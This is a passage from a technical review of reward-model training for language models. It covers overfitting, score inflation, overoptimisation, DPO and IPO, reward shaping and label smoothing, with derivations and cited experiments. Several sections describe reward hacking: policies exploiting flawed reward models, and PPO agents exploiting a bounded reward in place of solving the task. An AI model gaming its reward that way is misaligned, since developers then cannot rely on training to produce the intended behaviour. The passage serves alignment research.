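What the penalty restrains is the level of the scores. Let a be the average of the two scores in a pair. Over random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is about

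λ × (squared mean of a + variance of a / B).

With λ = 0.001 and B = 128, an overall mean of 5 adds 0.025 to the loss. If the mean is zero but the level varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 5, the penalty adds only 0.0002.

The gradient of the stated penalty is the batch average divided by B, which is the same for every response in the batch, so the penalty doesn't push back a score of 20 in a batch that averages zero. The paper describes a stronger effect, in which the penalty pushes each score back in proportion to its own size. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, on the average squared score, which would limit the gaps between scores.

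The improvement in the tests is real, but its cause is unclear. The penalty may keep all the features from drifting together, which the logistic loss does nothing to prevent. The hinge loss, which stops the gaps from growing, beat the logistic loss in only five of the twelve tests with new prompts or new models. This only weakly supports the idea that large gaps cause the errors.

Hong and colleagues also used an 8B reward model trained with the penalty to train a policy. The policy's answers were about 40 percent shorter than those of a policy trained with a comparison reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate was 9.0 percent, compared with 8.4 percent. Other researchers had trained and released the comparison model, so the penalty may not be the only difference between the two reward models.

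### Similar responses learn slowly

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, examine which pairs have the most influence on training. For the head, the gradient from one pair has the length

predicted chance of the opposite choice × distance between the two hidden vectors.

For the layers below, they prove only an upper bound of this form, but in measurements the distance correlated well with how strongly all the parameters together affect the gap. The correlation was 0.93 for a 2B Gemma model, and for Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 0.68 at the start to 0.93 after some training.

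Two pairs that the model gets equally wrong can therefore receive very different corrections. In RewardBench, the two responses in a pair lie closest together in the reasoning category, which also has the weakest gradients. One such pair consists of two programs for finding the largest prime factor of n. They differ only in that the correct one tests whether each divisor j is prime, while the wrong one tests n.

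With a linear head, the distance between a pair's features affects its score gap even more than its gradient. A step along the feature difference z widens the pair's own gap in proportion to ‖z‖². If two pairs have unrelated features and one distance is ten times the other, the wider pair's gap initially grows 100 times as fast. With enough training, the difference between the two gaps settles at log 100, about 4.6, and the closer pair then has the larger gradient. A short run therefore favours pairs that are far apart, but late in a very long run most of the gradient comes from pairs that are close together.

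As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between paired responses and divides it by the pair's own distance. In the linear example, this reduces the initial difference in speed from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. It does not change the maximum-margin limit for fixed features, because multiplying a pair's loss by a constant c late in training has the same effect as lowering its gap by log c, and this shift becomes negligible as the gaps grow.

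With 80,000 training pairs, NormBT improved average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points across four combinations of model and data set. In a smaller experiment with five random seeds, the gain on reasoning was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The formula uses a running average of the distance because distances drift as the features change. Without the running average, average accuracy in one setting was 4.5 points lower than with the ordinary loss.

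NormBT also risks giving more weight to pairs that are close together only because the two responses are equally good and the label is arbitrary. In the earlier maximum-margin example, one such pair determined the model's weight on style. Xie and colleagues use data with few near-ties and acknowledge that noisier data may need extra handling. They show that close pairs benefit from more weight early in training, but they trained every model for one epoch, so they don't show what happens to these pairs in a second.

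### A linear head against the model's own probabilities

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained for between 5 and 50 epochs. They compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which have no head. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities, as direct preference optimization does, and its score is

β log(probability of the response / its probability under the original model),

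where β is a constant. Both kinds trained on the same pairs with the same logistic loss, starting from the same language models.

| Training data | Epochs | Test | Linear head | Own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 2,000 pairs | 5 | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH, 1,000 pairs | 5 | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
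| | | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Hamiltonian cycles, 1,000 graphs | 15 | New graphs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Agreeing with statements, 80 prompts | 50 | New prompts, paraphrased responses | 100% | 1.9% |

In all these experiments, both kinds of model ranked more than 99 percent of the training pairs correctly. Many solutions achieve this, and the two kinds reach different ones because of implicit bias.

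If the hidden vectors are fixed, one gradient step on a linear head changes a new response's score in proportion to h·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h is the new response's hidden vector and h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden vectors of the preferred and rejected training responses. The new response's words affect this change only through h, so if "certainly" and "yes" have similar hidden vectors, training the model to prefer "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

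An implicit reward model's score depends on the exact wording of a response. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words that fit the same context, including "certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one, which explains the 1.9 percent in the last row.

Razin and colleagues prove a result for an extreme case, in which every training response is a single token and only the output layer, which has one weight vector u per token, is trained. The gap between two responses a and b to the same prompt depends only on (u_a − u_b)·h, because the sum that normalises the probabilities is the same for both and cancels. Each training step therefore changes only the weight vectors of tokens that appear in the training pairs. Two tokens that never appear keep their original weights, so the gap between them stays at zero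 however long training continues. The model's accuracy on such pairs is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

The linear head can do better because, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, it converges to the maximum-margin direction, so it eventually orders correctly every new pair that this direction orders correctly. In the experiment on agreeing with statements, Razin and colleagues calculated this direction from the hidden vectors of the untrained language models. It correctly ordered all the paraphrased pairs for instruction-tuned models and about 97 percent for base models. The theoretical limit is therefore a good solution for this easy task, although the results after 50 epochs do not show that training came close to it.

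The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment rules out another explanation for the poor performance of implicit reward models, that they must learn to write responses in order to judge them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and finding one is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward model recognised correct cycles 99.3 percent of the time but could not generate any.

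### How far training gets into the theory's regime

After one epoch of training, a reward model is probably not yet in the regime that the theory describes, because the maximum-margin direction begins to dominate only when every training pair is in the right order. The Qwen model of Hong and colleagues ordered 85 percent of new pairs correctly after one epoch. It had seen each training pair only once, so its accuracy on those pairs was presumably not much higher, and perhaps one in seven was still in the wrong order.

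Five epochs on a small data set can reach this regime. In the UltraFeedback runs of Razin and colleagues, training accuracy was above 99.3 percent and the average training loss was below 0.04. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average training gap must have been at least 3.2. On RewardMATH the loss was below 0.005, which requires an average gap of at least 5.3. These runs took only about 310 and 160 steps, respectively. Fine-tuning all the parameters can therefore fit nearly every label, at least for one or two thousand pairs. Fitting a hundred thousand pairs may take longer.

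Even if the asymptotic growth law applied from the second epoch onwards, gaps would grow too slowly to explain the overfitting. Suppose a calibrated model has 75 percent accuracy, an average loss of about 0.51 on new pairs, and a typical training gap of 3 after one epoch. Under gradient descent, that gap would grow by log 2, or about 0.7, in the second epoch, and by a total of 2.3 by the end of the tenth. If the gaps of new pairs widened by the same factor, their average loss would rise by less than 0.01 after the second epoch and reach about 0.55 after the tenth.

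With Adam the gaps can grow faster. But even if the second epoch doubled every gap, the loss would reach only about 0.58, and accuracy would still be 75 percent. So wider gaps could explain some of the rise in held-out loss, but not a fall in accuracy.

### Four explanations for early overfitting

Memorised label noise fits the timing best, since the network can begin to fit individual labels in the second epoch. Because the network uses the same parameters for many responses, fitting one wrong label also changes the scores of other responses. If these changes add random errors to the gaps of new pairs, with the same standard deviation as the original gaps, accuracy in the calibrated model above falls from 75 to 68 percent and the average loss rises from 0.51 to about 0.65. Doubling every gap has a much smaller effect.

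The experiments with clean labels also suggest this. Models with linear heads were 98 to 100 percent accurate on new examples after 15 epochs of training on Hamiltonian cycles or 50 on agreement with statements. By contrast, overfitting began early in the experiments of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, where the labels were drawn at random from predicted probabilities. The comparison isn't conclusive, because judging whether a cycle is correct is also more clear-cut than judging which answer people prefer.

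A second explanation is that long training damages the features. Hong and colleagues measured the effective rank of the hidden vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. In an 8B reward model trained with the ordinary loss, the rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, a set of test comparisons. With the sum-to-zero penalty, it was between 33 and 34 on both. The lower rank on the training data may be an early sign that features are contracting around the training pairs, though 23 is still far more than the one dimension of the two-point optimum. The two data sets also differ in content, which can change the rank by itself.

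Feature change and memorisation are compatible explanations. If the head barely moves, as in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the network can fit a wrong label only by changing the features of the two responses. To check whether the features still contain the relevant information, one could refit only the head on fresh comparisons and measure accuracy on new pairs. If accuracy recovers, they do, and the damage lies in how the model uses that information.

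The third explanation is that reward models rely on shortcuts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer response was preferred in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in open preference data sets. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by favouring long responses, whatever their content. RM-Bench tests for this by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer is more elaborate in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in hard ones.

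| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, logistic loss | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sum-to-zero penalty, λ = 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logistic loss | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The Llama results are from Hong and colleagues, and the Gemma results are from *Patterning in Practice*. Both models did worse than chance on the hard comparisons when trained with the ordinary loss. On hard questions from ordinary chat, the Gemma model chose the correct answer 30 percent of the time.

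For the last row, the researchers estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the losses on RM-Bench. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to improve the hard comparisons at the expense of the easy ones. About 5 percent of pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14 on the easy ones, while overall accuracy barely changed. The sum-to-zero penalty has a similar but smaller effect. Both methods make the models rely less on style, but neither makes them more accurate when the two responses match in style.

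Shortcuts alone do not explain why a second epoch does harm, because a cue that helps on most pairs is among the first things a network learns. But memorisation could strengthen these shortcuts. In the earlier example of 1,000 contested pairs, the shared weight began to grow again once the model had fitted the minority labels. The weight on length could do the same, because pairs in which the shorter response won would limit it only until the network had memorised them. If so, accuracy on the hard comparisons should fall from epoch to epoch while accuracy on the easy ones holds steady or rises.

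Slow drift towards the maximum-margin direction is the least likely of the four. In the earlier example with one mislabelled pair, training took more than 4,000 passes to rank that pair as labelled. Small batches and Adam shorten this time, but the runs described here lasted only a few hundred steps. The drift could matter for a small data set and a very long run, such as 50 epochs on 80 prompts, but in that case the limiting direction was already good.

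## What do inflated or uninformative scores do to the policy?

Flawed scores do harm mainly through the policy that developers train on them. Policy training usually maximises

average score − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions of responses. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Its strength β is measured in the same units as the scores, so if the scores grow and β stays fixed, the penalty becomes weaker.

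### The best policy for given scores

The best policy has a simple formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. For one prompt, let r(y) be the score of response y, let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives log Z − KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

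Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes only Z and does not change the policy. Multiplying all scores by s turns exp(r/β) into exp(sr/β), which is the same as dividing β by s.

Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equally often, and 70 percent of people prefer the first, so the correct score gap is 0.85. In the earlier example of a pair with one label, the gap reached 2.2 after 10 units of training time and 4.6 after 100. The table shows how often the best policy gives the second response.

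| Penalty strength β | Gap of 0.85 | Gap of 2.2 | Gap of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 10²⁰ |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the preference probabilities that the scores imply. At β = 0.1, even the correct gap almost eliminates the second response, so a policy can be one-sided without inflated scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can almost ignore minority preferences even when the reward model is perfect. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, the correct gap is 0.04. With β = 0.005 and responses that start out equally likely, the best policy gives the majority's choice 99.97 percent of the time.

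The starting policy also affects the result. If 70 percent of people prefer one of two responses but the starting policy gives it only 10 percent of the time, the best policy at β = 1 gives it only 21 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses, which makes the best policy proportional to exp(r) whatever the starting policy. In their test on Llama-2-7B, this lowered the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. The method relies on calibrated scores. If the score gap on the 70-30 pair were 4.6, the best policy would give the preferred response 99 percent of the time.

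### What normalisation removes

Before policy training, developers often standardise scores by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If long training has multiplied every score by the same factor, standardising removes that factor. Like temperature scaling, it doesn't help when some gaps between scores have grown far more than others.

Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain response, and one lucky label has put that response's score 13.8 above the others, which are nearly equal. Since exp(13.8) is about a million, the best policy at β = 1 gives this response half the time. If the lead were 6.9, the best policy would give it only 0.1 percent of the time.

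Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, standardises scores within a small group of responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 0 and a fifth scores 20, the standardised scores are −0.5 and 2. They would be the same if the fifth response had scored 0.2. Standardising limits the effect of an extreme score, but it also discards the strength of the preference and does not correct errors in the ranking.

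### Overoptimisation

When a policy trains on an imperfect reward model, its responses typically improve at first and then get worse, while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

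Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

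Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy gives longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. Random errors in the scores cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold score, by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

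To find out whether proxy reward models with little data needed more training steps, they trained them for four epochs instead of one. The gold score didn't change at all, whereas one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled the better one. The result therefore fits the idea that other reward models overfit early because they memorise label noise.

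Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain is at most

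σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K holds because a policy can raise its average reward only by moving away from the starting policy. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The best of 2pM normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average, so squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, raises the attainable gain by about 41 percent. The formula also implies that K should grow in proportion to log M.

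The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained for one epoch on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gain. The results do not firmly establish the square root, since plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

### Scale and order

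Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores and still overoptimises, so a wrong order is enough to cause overoptimisation without inflated scores. Gao and colleagues expected a common scale factor to make little difference in their reinforcement learning runs too, because the runs mostly had no KL penalty and used Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient. For the same reason, their four-epoch check provides little evidence about the effect of inflated scores.

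In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a KL penalty did not change the curve of gold score against distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop earlier on that curve. If the penalty's coefficient β is fixed, larger scores weaken the penalty's effect, so the policy stops later. If scores under the starting policy are normally distributed, the best policy's distance d is proportional to the scores' standard deviation divided by β, so doubling the scores doubles d. By the paper's formula for reinforcement learning, doubling the scores would make a policy tuned to stop at the peak lose 39 percent of its gain in gold score, and multiplying them by 2.7 would wipe out the gain. Developers can avoid this loss by raising β in proportion to the scores, but doing so does not change the peak.

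When a response is rare, uneven inflation does damage that the order of the scores alone would not. In the one-in-a-million example, the best policy gives the faulty response half the time, at a KL divergence of 6.2. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a similar divergence, 5.9, but gives that response only 0.1 percent of the time, however large its lead in score, because it rarely appears among the 1,000 draws.

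### When the scores barely differ

Scores can also be in the right order but too close together. Suppose a policy gives one response with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and their scores differ by g. The slope of the average score with respect to the log-odds of the first response is p(1 − p)g, so a small gap means slow learning. The variance of the score, p(1 − p)g², also shrinks as the gap narrows.

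Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version for language models. To raise the average reward by a given amount, policy training needs time at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. This holds whether reward means the reward model's score or the true reward. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly. They also construct a reward model that orders every pair correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that orders nearly every pair incorrectly but makes training fast because it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

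The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on scores from several reward models, all normalised to a common scale, with ArmoRM as the true reward. One reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller differences between their scores, which gave it a variance of 0.11. The five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but correctly ordered only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses. Training on the compressed scores still raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on scores from less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, an ordinary reward model even raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did.

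After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to have low variance. Accuracy mattered more later, when training on the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes lowered the true reward. Best-of-n sampling also depends on accuracy, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, whatever its variance.

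Other researchers have built on the link between reward variance and training speed. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards and uses this result to choose training prompts. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values and reports faster training.

Long training of the reward model may raise or lower the variance of the scores across the policy's responses, depending on whether the scores have limits. Without limits, the variance grows. For two equally likely responses whose scores differ by g, the variance is g²/4, which is 1.2 at a gap of 2.2 and 5.3 at a gap of 4.6. Standardising the scores removes this increase.

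When a reward model's scores are bounded, long training can raise or lower the variance of the scores the policy receives. In the theory of reward collapse, training on ranked lists of five responses with scores between 0 and 1 ends with scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the policy gives all five responses equally often, the variance is 0.20, compared with 0.125 for evenly spaced scores. But once the policy gives only the two best responses, the variance is zero and the policy can't learn which of them is better. Training a reward model with bounded scores for a long time should therefore help a poor policy and hold back a good one. No experiment seems to have tracked this variance over many epochs of reward-model training.

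### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself as an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive its score by solving the formula for the best policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the score gap. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let

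h = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)).

The score gap is then βh, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−βh)). If the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum and the networks are flexible enough, DPO and the two-stage method have the same best policy.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every label for a pair favours the same response, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the best gap is infinite. The best policy then never gives the rejected response, however large the weight β on the KL penalty is. Most preference data has only one label per pair, so this happens even when people disagree about which response is better.

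The same argument applies in principle to a policy trained on a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the two-stage method is more robust in practice because reward models underfit, so their scores stay finite and the penalty remains effective. Training the reward model for only one epoch would have this effect. In DPO, the growing gap changes the policy directly. At β = 0.1, a gap of 4.6 means the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of 10²⁰. Stopping training early limits the damage in DPO too.

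An experiment with three possible responses illustrates the problem. Each pair has one label, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. After 18,000 steps of DPO, the policy gave only A at every penalty strength tested.

DPO also overoptimises in real language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula fits well, although a quadratic curve in d has a similar error. The fit does not show that infinite gaps cause the decline in win rate, since a wrong order can produce the same curve.

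### A squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how preference probabilities are converted into scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of people who prefer the first response. Raising q from 99 to 99.9 percent adds as much to the gap as raising it from 50 to 91 percent. Their method instead maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

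This leads to a simple loss for each comparison, known as identity preference optimization (IPO):

(h − 1/(2β))².

The best h for a single label is 1/(2β), which is finite and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and everyone prefers the first, the best policy gives the first 62 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99.3 percent at β = 0.1, while DPO pushes that share toward 100 percent at either value of β. For a pair with ten labels split 7 to 3, the best h is 0.2/β. In the test with three responses, the policy stayed close to its starting point when β was large. These experiments used only a few abstract options, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that the loss produces better language models.

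With one label per pair, every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this pushes responses of nearly equal quality too far apart and holds back pairs with a clear winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also proves that the loss can be zero while the policy still gives the rejected response more often, if the starting policy favoured it strongly enough. For example, the target at β = 0.1 is h = 5, so a rejected response that starts out exp(8) times as likely as the preferred one ends up exp(3), or about 20, times as likely. This is partly intended, because a KL penalty is meant to preserve the starting policy's tendencies, but a fixed target preserves them however clear the preference is.

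### Capping the scores

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before policy training, a form of reward shaping. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace each score r with the logistic function of r − r_ref, where r_ref is the score of a response from the starting policy. The result is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats the reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. By default they average this probability over ten reference responses, though using one worked about as well.

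They compared this with other transformations by training Gemma 2B for one epoch with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then judged the policies' answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 questions. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and the starting policy counts as 50 percent.

| Treatment of the scores | Win rate |
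|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the lead over reference responses | 70.8% |

Standardising failed completely, so a common scale factor was not the main problem. Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the running mean. The policies that collapsed did so once their average score passed about 6. When Fu and colleagues converted scores into predicted preferences, the predictions matched the actual win rate up to about 80 percent, but beyond that the win rate fell. The reward model was therefore overconfident about the responses the policy was learning to produce.

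The cap hardly limits the best policy in these runs, because the KL penalty was only 0.005 and a difference of 1 in the capped score can still change the odds by a factor of exp(200). The benefit more likely comes from the shape of the curve. At a lead of 6, the slope of the logistic function is about 1 percent of its slope at zero, so increasing the lead further adds little reward, and training ends before the policy does so. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also increased the win rate, but the logistic transformation did better at a similar average score. The logistic transformation also kept its high win rate over two epochs, while rescaling between the minimum and maximum did not.

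Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that the logistic function has the lowest gradient variance of all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. This can't be right as stated, since the logistic function multiplied by one half also meets these conditions and has a quarter of the gradient variance. With GRPO, the policy did not exploit the reward model even without the transformation, which made only a slight difference late in training.

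Capping scores cannot correct their order. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO on two small tasks exploited a reward whose total had a proven upper limit instead of solving the task, even though solving it would have earned more reward.

A cap can also make good scores uninformative. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that cutting scores off at a maximum reduced exploitation but removed the differences among the best responses, and sometimes gave worse results than the original scores. The logistic function has the same weakness when a reward model has trained for too long. It turns leads of 0.5 and 1 over the reference response into 0.62 and 0.73, but if training has inflated those leads to 5 and 10, they become 0.993 and 0.99995. Dividing the scores by a temperature fitted on new comparisons before applying the logistic function would restore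 most of the difference.

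## Which changes to the loss give scores a finite limit?

Temperatures and caps correct scores after the reward model is trained, but developers can also change the training loss so that the scores stop growing on their own. They can test such a change by taking a network that orders every training pair correctly and multiplying its scores by ever larger numbers. If the loss eventually rises, the best scores are finite. If it keeps falling, the scores still grow without limit, and developers then need to check whether the new loss changes the direction in which they grow.

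### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε, as if a share ε of annotators would have chosen the other response. For a score gap g the loss becomes

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−g)) + ε log(1 + exp(g)) = log(1 + exp(−g)) + εg.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives the form on the right, which is the logistic loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) likewise treats smoothing as a soft penalty on the distances between a model's outputs. When the gap is large, widening it further increases the penalty more than it reduces the logistic loss, so the total rises. The total is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), where the predicted chance of the opposite choice equals ε. With ε = 0.1, this gap is log 9, about 2.2.

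Every pair with one label gets this gap, whether 55 or 99 percent of people would agree with the label. Ranked lists of the same length also get the same spread for every prompt. With three responses and ε = 0.1, the scores that minimize the loss are 1.63 apart between adjacent responses. Smoothing therefore stops the growth but does not prevent reward collapse. It also narrows gaps that were already correct. For the pair with ten labels split 7 to 3, the smoothed frequency is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

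A finite limit doesn't keep the scores in the right order either. In the earlier example with 999 correct comparisons and one mislabelled one, a weight of 2.2 on quality and 8.8 on the irrelevant quirk of style gives all 1,000 comparisons a gap of exactly 2.2. These weights have the same 1 to 4 ratio as in the maximum-margin solution. Any loss with one finite target for all pairs leads to this ratio, so developers would still have to stop training early to avoid it.

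*GRAM* used smoothing with ε = 0.1 to train a language model that reads two responses and names the better one. The researchers call smoothing critical to the model's accuracy. The full method beat an ordinary reward model by 11.0 points on RewardBench, but it also used a different architecture and an extra training stage on unlabelled responses. Each stage lasted one epoch, so the gain is not evidence about long training.

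### Penalties on the scores

A squared penalty on the scores also gives a finite limit. Suppose the loss for a pair with scores a and b is

log(1 + exp(−(a − b))) + 0.01(a² + b²).

For a given gap g, the penalty is smallest when the scores are g/2 and −g/2, where it equals 0.005g². The best gap then satisfies 1/(1 + exp(g)) = 0.01g, so it is about 3.4. Weight decay led to the same equation, but at typical settings it needs millions of steps to take effect. The score penalty acts directly on the output, so it balances the logistic loss as soon as the gap gets near 3.4. Plain training on a single comparison reaches that gap after about 30 units of time.

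The penalty is weak at small gaps, so it distorts contested pairs less than smoothing does. When ten labels split 7 to 3 and the penalty applies to each label, the gap is 0.81 instead of the correct 0.85. But all pairs with one label still end up with the same gap, and their scores are 1.7 and −1.7 whatever the prompt. The penalty also removes any real difference in average quality between prompts, along with the arbitrary differences. The sum-to-zero penalty, by contrast, does not limit the gaps.

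### Margins and weights

Some developers know how strong each preference is and subtract a margin term m from the gap, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

log(1 + exp(−(g − m))).

The developer chooses the constant m, unlike the margin in the maximum-margin theorem. The loss still falls as the gap g grows, however large the gap already is, so the scores have no finite limit. Once the gap is large, the loss is close to exp(m) × exp(−g), so the margin term only multiplies the pair's gradient by exp(m). With m = 3, that makes the gradient about 20 times as large as it would be without the margin term.

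If each gap is a separate parameter, the margin term raises the gap by about m. Pairs with m = 1 and m = 3 have gaps of 5.5 and 7.5 at t = 100, and 14.8 and 16.8 at t = 1 million. The difference stays at 2, but both predicted probabilities are practically 1. That difference would still affect a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty, but standardising the scores would shrink it more and more as the gaps grow.

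If the pairs share a linear head, the margin terms do not change the limiting direction. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, 2021) proves this for two-class classifiers, both for constants added inside the loss and for weights that multiply it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) adds that weights also leave the 1/log t rate of convergence unchanged. Its error bound has a smaller constant when the weights resemble the coefficients of the support vectors, so well-chosen weights can still speed up training.

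The effect of weighting also fades in deep networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018), convolutional networks learned to tell cats from dogs, with relative class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of images a network classified as dogs. On a typical test image, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82 percent figure is somewhat inflated because each weighted model was a majority vote over nine seeds. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment with the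 same outcome.

A squared penalty on the model's weights restored some of the effect of the class weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The theory predicts this difference, since only the penalty keeps the model's weights finite. But how much the class weights matter then depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to choose that strength.

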